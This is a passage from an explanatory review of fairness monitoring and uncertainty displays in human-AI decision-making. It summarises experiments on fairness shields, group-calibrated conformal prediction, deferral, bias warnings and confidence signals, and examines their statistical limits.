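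An audit describes a model on one set of past cases. A runtime fairness monitor recalculates a measure as decisions come in and warns when the gap passes a limit. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe a tool in which a user can write such a rule in one line. A rule for missed cases, for example, issues a warning when

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=0)\big| > \epsilon$$

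where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the user will tolerate.

The tool also analysed records of content moderation in the Google Play Store from December 2025. Software alone handled over 90% of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. The German share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden. The records show a difference in how the store reached its decisions, but they do not show whether German speakers got worse ones.

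A raw gap jumps around while data are scarce. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, extend monitors they first published in 2023, which report an interval for the gap after every decision. For the difference between two groups' loan approval rates, their basic formula gives a margin of error of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{t}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

after $t$ decisions on each group, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 2,950 decisions on each group. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

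This guarantee holds at any one moment, but a monitor that reports after every decision has thousands of chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, which gives a 95% probability that all the intervals are right. By their formula, this widens the margin after 2,950 decisions on each group from 5 points to about 11.

The number of observations needed becomes impractically large when some of the factors driving the decisions are hidden from the monitor. In a simulated bank with hidden information about applicants, the researchers calculated that bringing the margin for the approval gap down to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, partly because they had to assume a very cautious limit on how long past events keep influencing new ones. All their tests used simulations.

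Selection rates require only the decisions and the group labels, but missed-case rates also require the actual outcomes, which may arrive late. Baumeister and colleagues tried their monitor on past data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking each prediction means waiting two years to see whether the person reoffends, so in live use a warning would describe the model as it was two years earlier. Some outcomes are never known. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital may do no further tests on a patient whose X-ray the model classified as clear.

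*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents software that changes decisions, whereas monitors like these only warn. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it. It keeps a count for each group and overrules the model where necessary to hold the gap between groups below a limit after a set number of decisions, such as 100, with the lowest expected total penalty. The shield kept the gap within the limit in every case. Without it, the gap in selection rates exceeded the limit in 44% of cases, and the gap in acceptance rates among people who deserved acceptance did so in 65%.

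With a limit of 10 percentage points, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 9% in all the tests on selection rates, but ranged from under 2% to about 60% in the tests on deserving applicants.

Some of the gaps that a shield removes are due to chance. If a model accepts each applicant with a probability of 50%, and 50 people from each group apply, the acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points about 27% of the time. The shield will correct these gaps too, and may reject an applicant because of who happened to apply earlier. When an expert makes the decision, Cano and colleagues suggest letting the shield adjust the model's output before the expert sees it. The expert would not know that the recommendation had changed unless the screen also showed a message saying so.

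### Flags on a single case

An operator assessing one patient needs more specific information than a group statistic. Software can warn the operator when the patient belongs to a group on which the model performs poorly, with a message such as "This model misses more pneumonia in children under two".

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have pneumonia, and the model correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. If it misses 10% of cases in the first group, a patient it clears there has a 2.7% chance of having pneumonia. If it misses 20% in the second, the chance is 5.3%. The roughly doubled risk justifies flagging the second group, but about 95 of every 100 cleared patients who get the flag are healthy, so as a warning about an individual reading it is nearly always a false alarm. The flag makes more sense as a reason to order a second test more readily for everyone in the group.

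Software can also change only the group attribute and run the model again. If a loan model rejects a woman's application but accepts the same application marked "male", that single case proves that the attribute changed the outcome.

This swap test is harder to interpret when the attribute is medically relevant. Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells, is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in non-Jewish infants, according to Romano and colleagues. Suppose the rates are 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400,000, and an infant has a symptom that is 1,000 times more common with the disease than without it. The chance of Tay-Sachs is then about 20% if the infant has that ancestry and 0.25% if not. The swap test requires the same answer in both cases, so a model can pass only by being wrong in at least one of them.

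Software can therefore look for bias here by comparing the size of the change in the output with the size that the medical evidence supports, because a change alone is not enough to establish bias. This comparison is more informative once the record includes a genetic result, because ancestry was mostly a stand-in for the genes. If the answer still changes from 20% to 0.25%, the model probably gives ancestry too much weight. Some difference may still be legitimate. Romano and colleagues cite a finding that widely used genetic databases favour European variants, which makes a result less informative for other patients.

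Passing the swap test does not prove a model fair either. Romano and colleagues quote an example from criminal justice, where a woman usually poses a lower risk of future violence than a man with a comparable record, so a score that ignores sex passes the test but overstates women's risk. A model may also infer a person's group from another field, such as a postcode, so that changing the attribute itself has no effect. The test cannot be run this way on an X-ray, because it has no field for race to change.

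### Guarantees that fail small groups

The tools that signal uncertainty can themselves be biased. In conformal prediction, for example, the guaranteed rate at which answer sets contain the true answer is only an average over everybody. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports a talk in which Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania said that, under a 95% guarantee, the sets might never contain the true answer for a group making up less than 5% of the population. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients belong to such a group. If the sets contain the true answer for 950 of the other 960 patients and for none of the 40, the overall rate is still 95%.

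Gaps in practice can be much smaller. Romano and colleagues predicted how much medical care people in an American survey would use, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people.

The remedy is to calibrate by group. The software sorts the calibration cases by group and computes a separate cut-off for each, so that the guarantee holds within every group:

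$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid G = g\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This brought both groups in the survey to about 90%. The ranges, which had all been the same width, were now about 15% wider for white people than for non-white people. Romano and colleagues see this difference as a merit because it shows decision makers which group has the weaker predictions.

Calibration by group needs enough cases in each group. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 78% to 98%, depending on which cases were sampled. With a 95% target and fewer than 19 cases, the method can keep its guarantee only by listing every possible answer. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) points out that full protection requires a separate calibration for every combination of attributes, and proposes selecting the groups that need it.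 Roth described an algorithm that handles overlapping groups and aims for 95% coverage among women, among people over 80, and in any other group specified in advance.

The software also has to know each person's group, and Romano and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use it.

Equal coverage may not help people equally, either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave each of 600 people one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming it from a short biography, or recognising the emotion in a voice. Some participants worked alone. Others saw sets of possible answers from a model, with either one cut-off for everybody or a separate cut-off for each group. The groups were based on the age or gender of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings.

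The table's last two columns compare how much the sets improved participants' odds of a right answer for the group they helped most and the group they helped least. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped equally with all groups.

| Task | Coverage gap, one cut-off (points) | Coverage gap, cut-off per group (points) | Help ratio, one cut-off | Help ratio, cut-off per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
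| Biographies | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Calibrating by group nearly closed the coverage gaps but made the help less equal in all three tasks. To cover a group on which the model is less accurate, the software has to give longer sets, which help people less. In the photograph task, the difference in average set length between age groups rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Participants who saw these sets did slightly worse on photographs of older people than participants with no help, though this result, like several others for single groups, could be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long across groups instead. That would bring back unequal coverage, so a hospital would have to choose between a guarantee that holds for every group and a tool that is about equally useful for every group.

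### Deferral can widen the gaps

Deferral means withholding the model's prediction and leaving the decision to the operator, usually when the model's confidence is low. This should raise accuracy on the remaining cases. Jones and colleagues found that it did so on average across five datasets, but some groups benefited less than others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model deferred more.

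The cause is that a model can be wrong with high confidence. If it has learned to use chest tubes as a sign of fluid around the lung, it may give a patient without a tube a confident but wrong negative result. The tool keeps that result because it defers only cases where the model's confidence is low. In the experiment on pleural effusion, deferring more cases sometimes raised accuracy in the worst group and sometimes lowered it. Jones and colleagues got better results from models they had trained to be about equally accurate in every group before any deferral. Deferral then helped all the groups, but the training required group labels.

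Deferring too many of a group's cases to a human can also harm that group. Sargeant and colleagues argue that lenders often have less data, or noisier data, on applicants from under-represented groups, so a model that defers low-confidence cases sends more of these applicants to manual review, where decisions are slower and vary with the loan officer. This is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases under British law, not an experiment.

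Deferral rates do not always differ between groups, and a difference may have a cause other than bias. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions, with a threshold that deferred 20% of cases overall. The rate was between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and those who had not given a gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older students get harder questions.

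There is less evidence from medicine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that the standard fairness tests for medical imaging leave out deferral. A hospital that wants to know which patients' cases its tool defers will probably have to count them itself.

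## Whether people correct for bias once warned

A bias flag leaves the correction to the operator. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants out of 100 and gives women 8 points fewer than equally good men. A recruiter choosing between a woman who scored 70 and a man who scored 74 sees the message "This model underrates women". The recruiter has to notice the message, believe it, know the direction and size of the bias, and adjust by the right amount. Adding 8 points puts the woman ahead, 78 to 74. Adding 2 leaves her behind, and adding 20 puts her ahead even of a man who scored 85 and is the better applicant. The message gives only the direction of the bias, so even a recruiter who takes it seriously has to guess the size.

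### Without a warning, choices follow the model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), measured what happens when nobody warns the operator. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for interview. Two applicants were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which someone picked that person, so every remaining choice favoured one race by two to one.

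Participants first chose applicants without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations. Moderately biased recommendations either matched or reversed the rates at which three real language models had preferred White applicants. Severely biased recommendations always favoured the same race. The table gives the estimates for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring White applicants | Choices favouring White applicants |
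|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. But the study's design made the recommendations easy to go along with. The applicants were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, while a recruiter who uses the same model for months has more chances to spot a pattern.

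Distrusting the AI protected participants from its bias only in some cases. Some participants afterwards rated the recommendations as poor quality, yet when the AI was severely biased against White applicants for well-paid jobs, they favoured White applicants about 45 points less often than with no AI. Others rated the recommendations as unimportant to them. Their choices shifted by only 4 points on average when the severely biased AI followed racial stereotypes, recommending White applicants for well-paid jobs and other applicants for badly paid ones, but by 49 points when the bias ran the other way. These analyses were exploratory, and participants gave their ratings after the task, so the ratings may not reflect what they thought while choosing.

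Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when a racial group and a level of status share a response key, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first selected applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The test also measures a person's own associations and gives no information about the AI.

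### Noticing the bias

Somebody usually has to find a bias in an audit before an operator can see a flag for it. In a study of 16 model builders by Law and colleagues, the layout of the audit report affected how many unflagged measures they chose to investigate further. They picked an average of 0.56 when the report listed only the 12 measures that the software had flagged, and 2.25 when it showed every measure with those 12 highlighted. One participant looked beyond the flagged measures because wrongly rating an employee as below requirements seemed especially harmful, and a significance test does not account for harm.

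Operators can also notice a bias while using a model. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately trained on biased data. Among the applicants each person saw, the model predicted timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead and used a model that marked down graduates of women's colleges.

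Some participants also saw an explanation of the prediction, a bar chart showing how much each fact had raised or lowered it. The chart helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it included gender, but not when it included the university. With either version, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. Recognising a bias is therefore not enough to resist it, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions.

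More generally, research on explanations has produced mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites as examples a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues and a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Believing a general warning

Vicente and Matute tested plain warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors looking for an invented disease, and classified tissue images by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on every image of one type, which made up 10 of the 60 images. Bias here means a systematic error on one type of image, not a difference between groups of people. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

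In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online. Some of them read a single warning before starting, which said that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

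| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

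The warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while people were using the AI. People working without the AI got 96% of these images right, so most of the errors came from following the AI on images that people could have classified themselves. The wording may matter, since late in the AI phase "20% wrong" did better than no information and "80% correct" did not, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

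A biased model can also affect decisions after people stop using it. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced this carry-over, because once the AI was removed, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage, which weakens this evidence. The second experiment supports the conclusion better.

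In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice even though they had a good idea of how often it failed. They estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups' estimates were further off. Disbelief therefore does not explain why people followed bad advice. None of the warnings identified the images that the AI got wrong.

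### Knowing the direction and size

Goyal and colleagues gave participants more specific information. After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them how often the model had approved men and women. They also said that the model failed the "80% rule", an American guideline that the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Participants then judged ten more applicants.

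For people without the bar charts, this disclosure had no significant effect on decisions or on how fair they thought the model was. Some of the people who saw universities were also told which colleges were mostly attended by women. They became more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions were no fairer.

The disclosure did change decisions when people also had the charts, which showed how much gender or university had counted for each applicant. Participants who could see gender overturned more of the model's rejections of women. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants but wrongly approved more, so accuracy did not change significantly. Among participants who saw universities, approval rates for men and women became more equal. These gains may partly have offset the drop in women's approvals that the charts had caused. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone received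 the disclosure before the second round.

Professionals who received both a warning and details of each case still followed a biased model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), studied 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. Some used an AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The AI's screen also graded every characteristic, with, for example, two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". Other participants used an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and were told that it would not lead them to discriminate.

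The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. They had somewhat favoured women without AI, but favoured men when using the biased AI. The biased AI had less influence than in the résumé experiment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Participants had a financial reason not to correct the bias. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An operator may notice, believe and understand a flag but have no incentive to act on it. The experiment cannot show whether the warning reduced the biased AI's influence,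 because no group used that AI without the warning.

### A flag beside every decision

People can easily forget a warning they read only at the start. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a display that appeared with each decision. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. A red line on the chart marked the direction and size of the bias, and bars showed how much each characteristic contributed to it.

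Daish and colleagues report that the chart made people's decisions significantly fairer than the ones they made alone. They measured the gap between each person's accuracy on Black and on White candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was 27 points when people decided alone and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance tends to produce smaller gaps when there are more decisions. The last column shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if people were right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race, which is about how accurate the participants were.

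| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

The measured gaps closely match those expected from chance, so the improvement may be unrelated to the chart. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests they did.

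The experiment also gave people no real bias to correct, because the recommendations were right half the time for every group and the charts were randomly generated. There is still no evidence from a convincing test, which would use a model with a known bias, put an accurate flag beside the affected cases, and compare people's decisions with those of a group that used the same model without the flag.

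### When the person is biased too

Employers may prefer to remove the bias from the model, so that operators have nothing to correct. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, argue that this can fail when the operator is also biased.

Suppose a recruiter believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a skills test, while the true difference is 2. A model that ignores gender tells her the average for all applicants with a similar background. This can correct her idea of the overall level, but it contains no information about the difference between men and women, so she goes on rating men 10 points higher. If the model gives a separate average for each gender, she can learn that her belief was exaggerated. In the simplest version of the model developed by Gillis and colleagues, the average gap in her ratings becomes

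$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\delta + \frac{n}{2}\,\tau^2\,\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\,\tau^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap she believed in, $\Delta$ is the true gap, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual scores, $\tau^2$ measures how unsure she was of each group's average, and $n/2$ is the number of past applicants of each gender in the data. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\tau = 5$, four past applicants of each gender would reduce her gap from 10 points to 6, and 36 of each would reduce it to 2.8.

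With this recruiter making the decisions, the model that ignores gender therefore leaves the larger gap. If software decided alone, that model would produce no gap and the other model would produce a gap of about 2 points. The argument depends on accurate data and a recruiter who revises her beliefs rationally. A recruiter whose prejudice does not respond to evidence would not improve this way.

In an experiment whose results they call preliminary, Gillis and colleagues also asked 1,241 people to estimate other people's scores on a mathematics test. Some saw average scores for men and women combined, and others saw separate averages. The first group's estimates, weighted to reflect the people who had taken the test, were lower for women than for men, although women had done better. In the second group, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

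This fits the prediction, but apparently for a different reason. Participants who saw combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally, but they misjudged how education related to scores among women. Separate averages widened the gap between similar men and women, in women's favour.

Selective use of advice could also undo a correction. For example, a fair model might assess 100 pairs of equally good candidates, each a man and a woman, and recommend the woman in 50 of them. A manager who accepts every recommendation of a man but overrules 10 of those for a woman would hire 60 men and 40 women. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study overruled the fair AI in this way to suit their own preferences. Their analysis gives this conclusion little support, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as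 without one.

However, those preferences persisted. The fair AI removed the gap between men and women but not the gap between nationalities. An employer who wants to know whether hiring is fair therefore has to compare the final decisions across groups as well as the model's recommendations.

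## Showing uncertainty beside a prediction

Unlike a bias flag, which gives the same message about everyone in a group, a confidence score changes from case to case, so it could help a doctor decide which of the day's X-rays to read again. Whether such a score improves decisions depends partly on what counts as an improvement. In some experiments, people's trust matches the model's reliability more closely, meaning they accept its answers more often when it is likely to be right. In others, their decisions become more accurate. The hardest standard to meet is complementarity, in which the person and the model together outperform either one alone.

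Suppose a doctor reads 80% of X-rays correctly and a model reads 90% correctly. When the doctor sees the model's predictions with a confidence score beside each one, she gets 86% right. She does better than she did alone, but the hospital would make fewer errors by accepting every prediction.

### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall (a sudden loss of lift), but the two cases require nearly opposite responses, so wrong advice can be worse than none. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially if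 the display gave commands.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a decision aid better if they knew how far to trust it at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

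The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. But every pilot had the aid, so the experiment could not test whether pilots did better with it than without it. A cockpit may also suit this kind of signal unusually well, because an aircraft reacts within seconds and a pilot who has doubts can still reverse a decision, while a doctor who sends a patient home may hear nothing for weeks.

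### Better-matched trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Half saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The study used equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, so low-confidence predictions were more common than they would normally be.

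People who did not see the model's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the confidence chose the prediction more often when it was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing what the model predicted. Their trust therefore matched the model's reliability better, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that people and the model found the same cases hard. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. They mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, and their own judgement was no better when it was unsure.

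How much an uncertainty signal helps depends on how well the doctor reads the cases the model is unsure about, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is confident on 60 of 100 X-rays and gets 57 of them right. It is unsure on the other 40 and gets 24 right, for a total of 81. A doctor uses the signal as intended, following the model on the first 60 and her own judgement on the rest. If she reads 22 of the 40 correctly, the total is 79, which is worse than following the model on every X-ray. If she reads 30 correctly, the total is 87, which is better than following the model throughout. It is also better than she would do alone, provided she would get fewer than 57 of the first 60 right.

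Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them each person's marital status, which they withheld from the model. This made no significant difference overall. Leaving out marital status had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so the extra information was of little use. The groups were also small, with nine people in each of eight versions of the task, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

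*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 445 people did one of three tasks, including one that used the same collection of census records. Some worked alone, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. People who saw the uncertainty did make more accurate decisions than people who saw only the prediction.

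The signal in this experiment was better than a real tool could provide. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, measured how much the model's probabilities varied, and used the true answers to check that this variation tracked the model's errors. They call the method "reckless and naive" for anyone without those answers. Likewise, the hedges tested by Poelitz and colleagues helped only when the researchers used the correct answers to place them. People can evidently use a good signal, but these results do not show that an ordinary detector can provide one.

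### Answer sets on familiar and unfamiliar images

A conformal answer set is longer when the model is less certain. For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each from 1,000 possible labels. They preregistered their analysis plan. Four of each person's photographs were similar to the model's training data. The other twelve were out-of-distribution images, made by heavily blurring photographs or adding artificial snow or frost.

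One group saw no prediction. The second saw the model's top answer and its probability, the third saw the top ten answers with their probabilities, and the fourth saw a set of answers built to include the correct one 95% of the time. Everyone could also search the full list of labels.

People who saw no prediction labelled 41% of the photographs correctly, compared with 63% for those shown the model's top answer, 64% for those shown its top ten and 66% for those shown the answer set. Accepting the model's top answer every time would have scored about 58% on this mix of photographs, so people using any of the three displays did better than either people or the model alone. But the researchers had chosen half the photographs because the model did badly on them, so people had more errors to correct than they would in most jobs.

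Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of image. On hard familiar images with shorter answer sets, people shown the sets were right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for people shown the top ten answers and 56% for people shown only the top answer. When the sets were longer, accuracy with them fell to 53%. The shorter sets averaged 8 answers and the longer ones 51, according to the study's table of images, although its text gives smaller numbers. When people with answer sets got a familiar image wrong, the set contained the right answer about 60% of the time.

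On easy unfamiliar images, people were right 80% of the time with the sets, 86% with the top ten and 90% with the top answer. On hard unfamiliar images, the results depended on the length of the sets. The table shows how often each display contained the true answer and how often people chose it.

| What people saw | Shorter sets (30 answers on average): truth shown | Shorter sets: people right | Longer sets (91 answers on average): truth shown | Longer sets: people right |
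|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top answer | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Answer set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The answer sets nearly doubled people's accuracy on images with shorter sets but made no difference on images with longer ones, where the other two displays made people less accurate than they would have been without help. People without help found the images with longer sets much easier, even though the model was less certain about them. The length of a set measures how hard an image is for the model, which may have little to do with how hard it is for the operator.

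There are three reasons for caution about designing a tool that shows one answer for easy images and a set for hard ones. First, the researchers used the true labels to decide which images counted as hard, and a tool in use does not have them. Second, the answer sets were unusually reliable. Although the guarantee no longer applied, 90% of the sets for the hard altered images still contained the correct answer, because the sets grew as the model became less sure. Third, each kind of image included only ten examples, so a few odd photographs could have shifted the figures.

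Participants misjudged how much the displays helped them. They were willing to pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to use their display again, about twice what it had added to their earnings. They valued the top ten slightly more than the answer set, even though the answer set had helped them more.

### Numbers, colours and maps

Many people find probabilities hard to interpret. Colours are easier to take in but less precise than a percentage. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared numbers with colours by asking 104 people to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. A simulated AI ranked eight prepared replies, marking each with either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, it ranked the right reply second.

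Numbers worked better for one of those emails and colours for the other. For the first, the top reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. 84% of people who saw the lights chose correctly, compared with 96% of those who saw numbers. For the second, the replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. 88% of people who saw the lights chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the first email, while the two yellow lights helped them see that either reply to the second could be right.

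Two emails are too few to establish this, and numbers also did better on an email where the AI was right, for no clear reason. Still, the explanation points to a general problem with categories, which is that two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and look very different, while two quite different scores can share a colour. In a second experiment by Marusich and colleagues, several ways of drawing the same uncertainty worked about equally well, which suggests the quality of the signal matters more than its format.

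One experiment in stroke rehabilitation found a large benefit from a map that placed the patient among the most similar earlier cases. The 29 participants were nine therapists experienced with stroke patients and 20 other health workers or students. They watched videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink, and rated the quality of the movement with help from a model. They saw the map for half the cases and the model's confidence as a number for the other half. They could open each earlier case on the map to see images of the movement, how the model had done on it, and how much therapists had agreed about it.

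People made the right decision 74% of the time with the map and 66% with the number. Experienced therapists and novices gained about equally. The model was right on 10 of every 14 cases, or 71%, so people who saw the number would have done better by accepting every prediction. Much of the map's benefit came from people rejecting fewer of the model's right answers. The map therefore reduced under-trust, whereas designers usually add uncertainty signals to reduce over-trust.

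The map's benefit may not be due entirely to its visual format. The number came from the model's highest probability, while the map came from a distance-based detector, which had done better in the researchers' own tests. The map also let people compare the patient on the screen with other patients, which a percentage cannot do.

People may also need to know what to do with a doubtful prediction. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025), a preregistered study, found that showing uncertainty did not improve joint performance over showing recommendations alone, or help people understand the AI better. Another group also received guidance on what humans and the AI each do well. These participants were significantly better at relying on themselves when they were right to do so, and joint performance improved to some extent. A hospital could similarly tell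 doctors that its model often misses pneumonia behind the heart, if someone has measured this.

### Learning to read a miscalibrated signal

Operators may be able to correct for a misleading score once they have seen how often it is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

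Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's prediction of the most common colour and its confidence, and judged whether the prediction was right. They learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by working out what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

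For one group, confidence above 50% meant the AI was probably right. For an overconfident AI, the threshold was 75%, and for an underconfident one it was 25%. For the last group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and low confidence meant it was probably right.

| AI's confidence | People right in rounds 1–10 | People right in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
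| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence. The reversed signal was much harder, and 44% of that group never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into the accuracy $v$ that a person expects:

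$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

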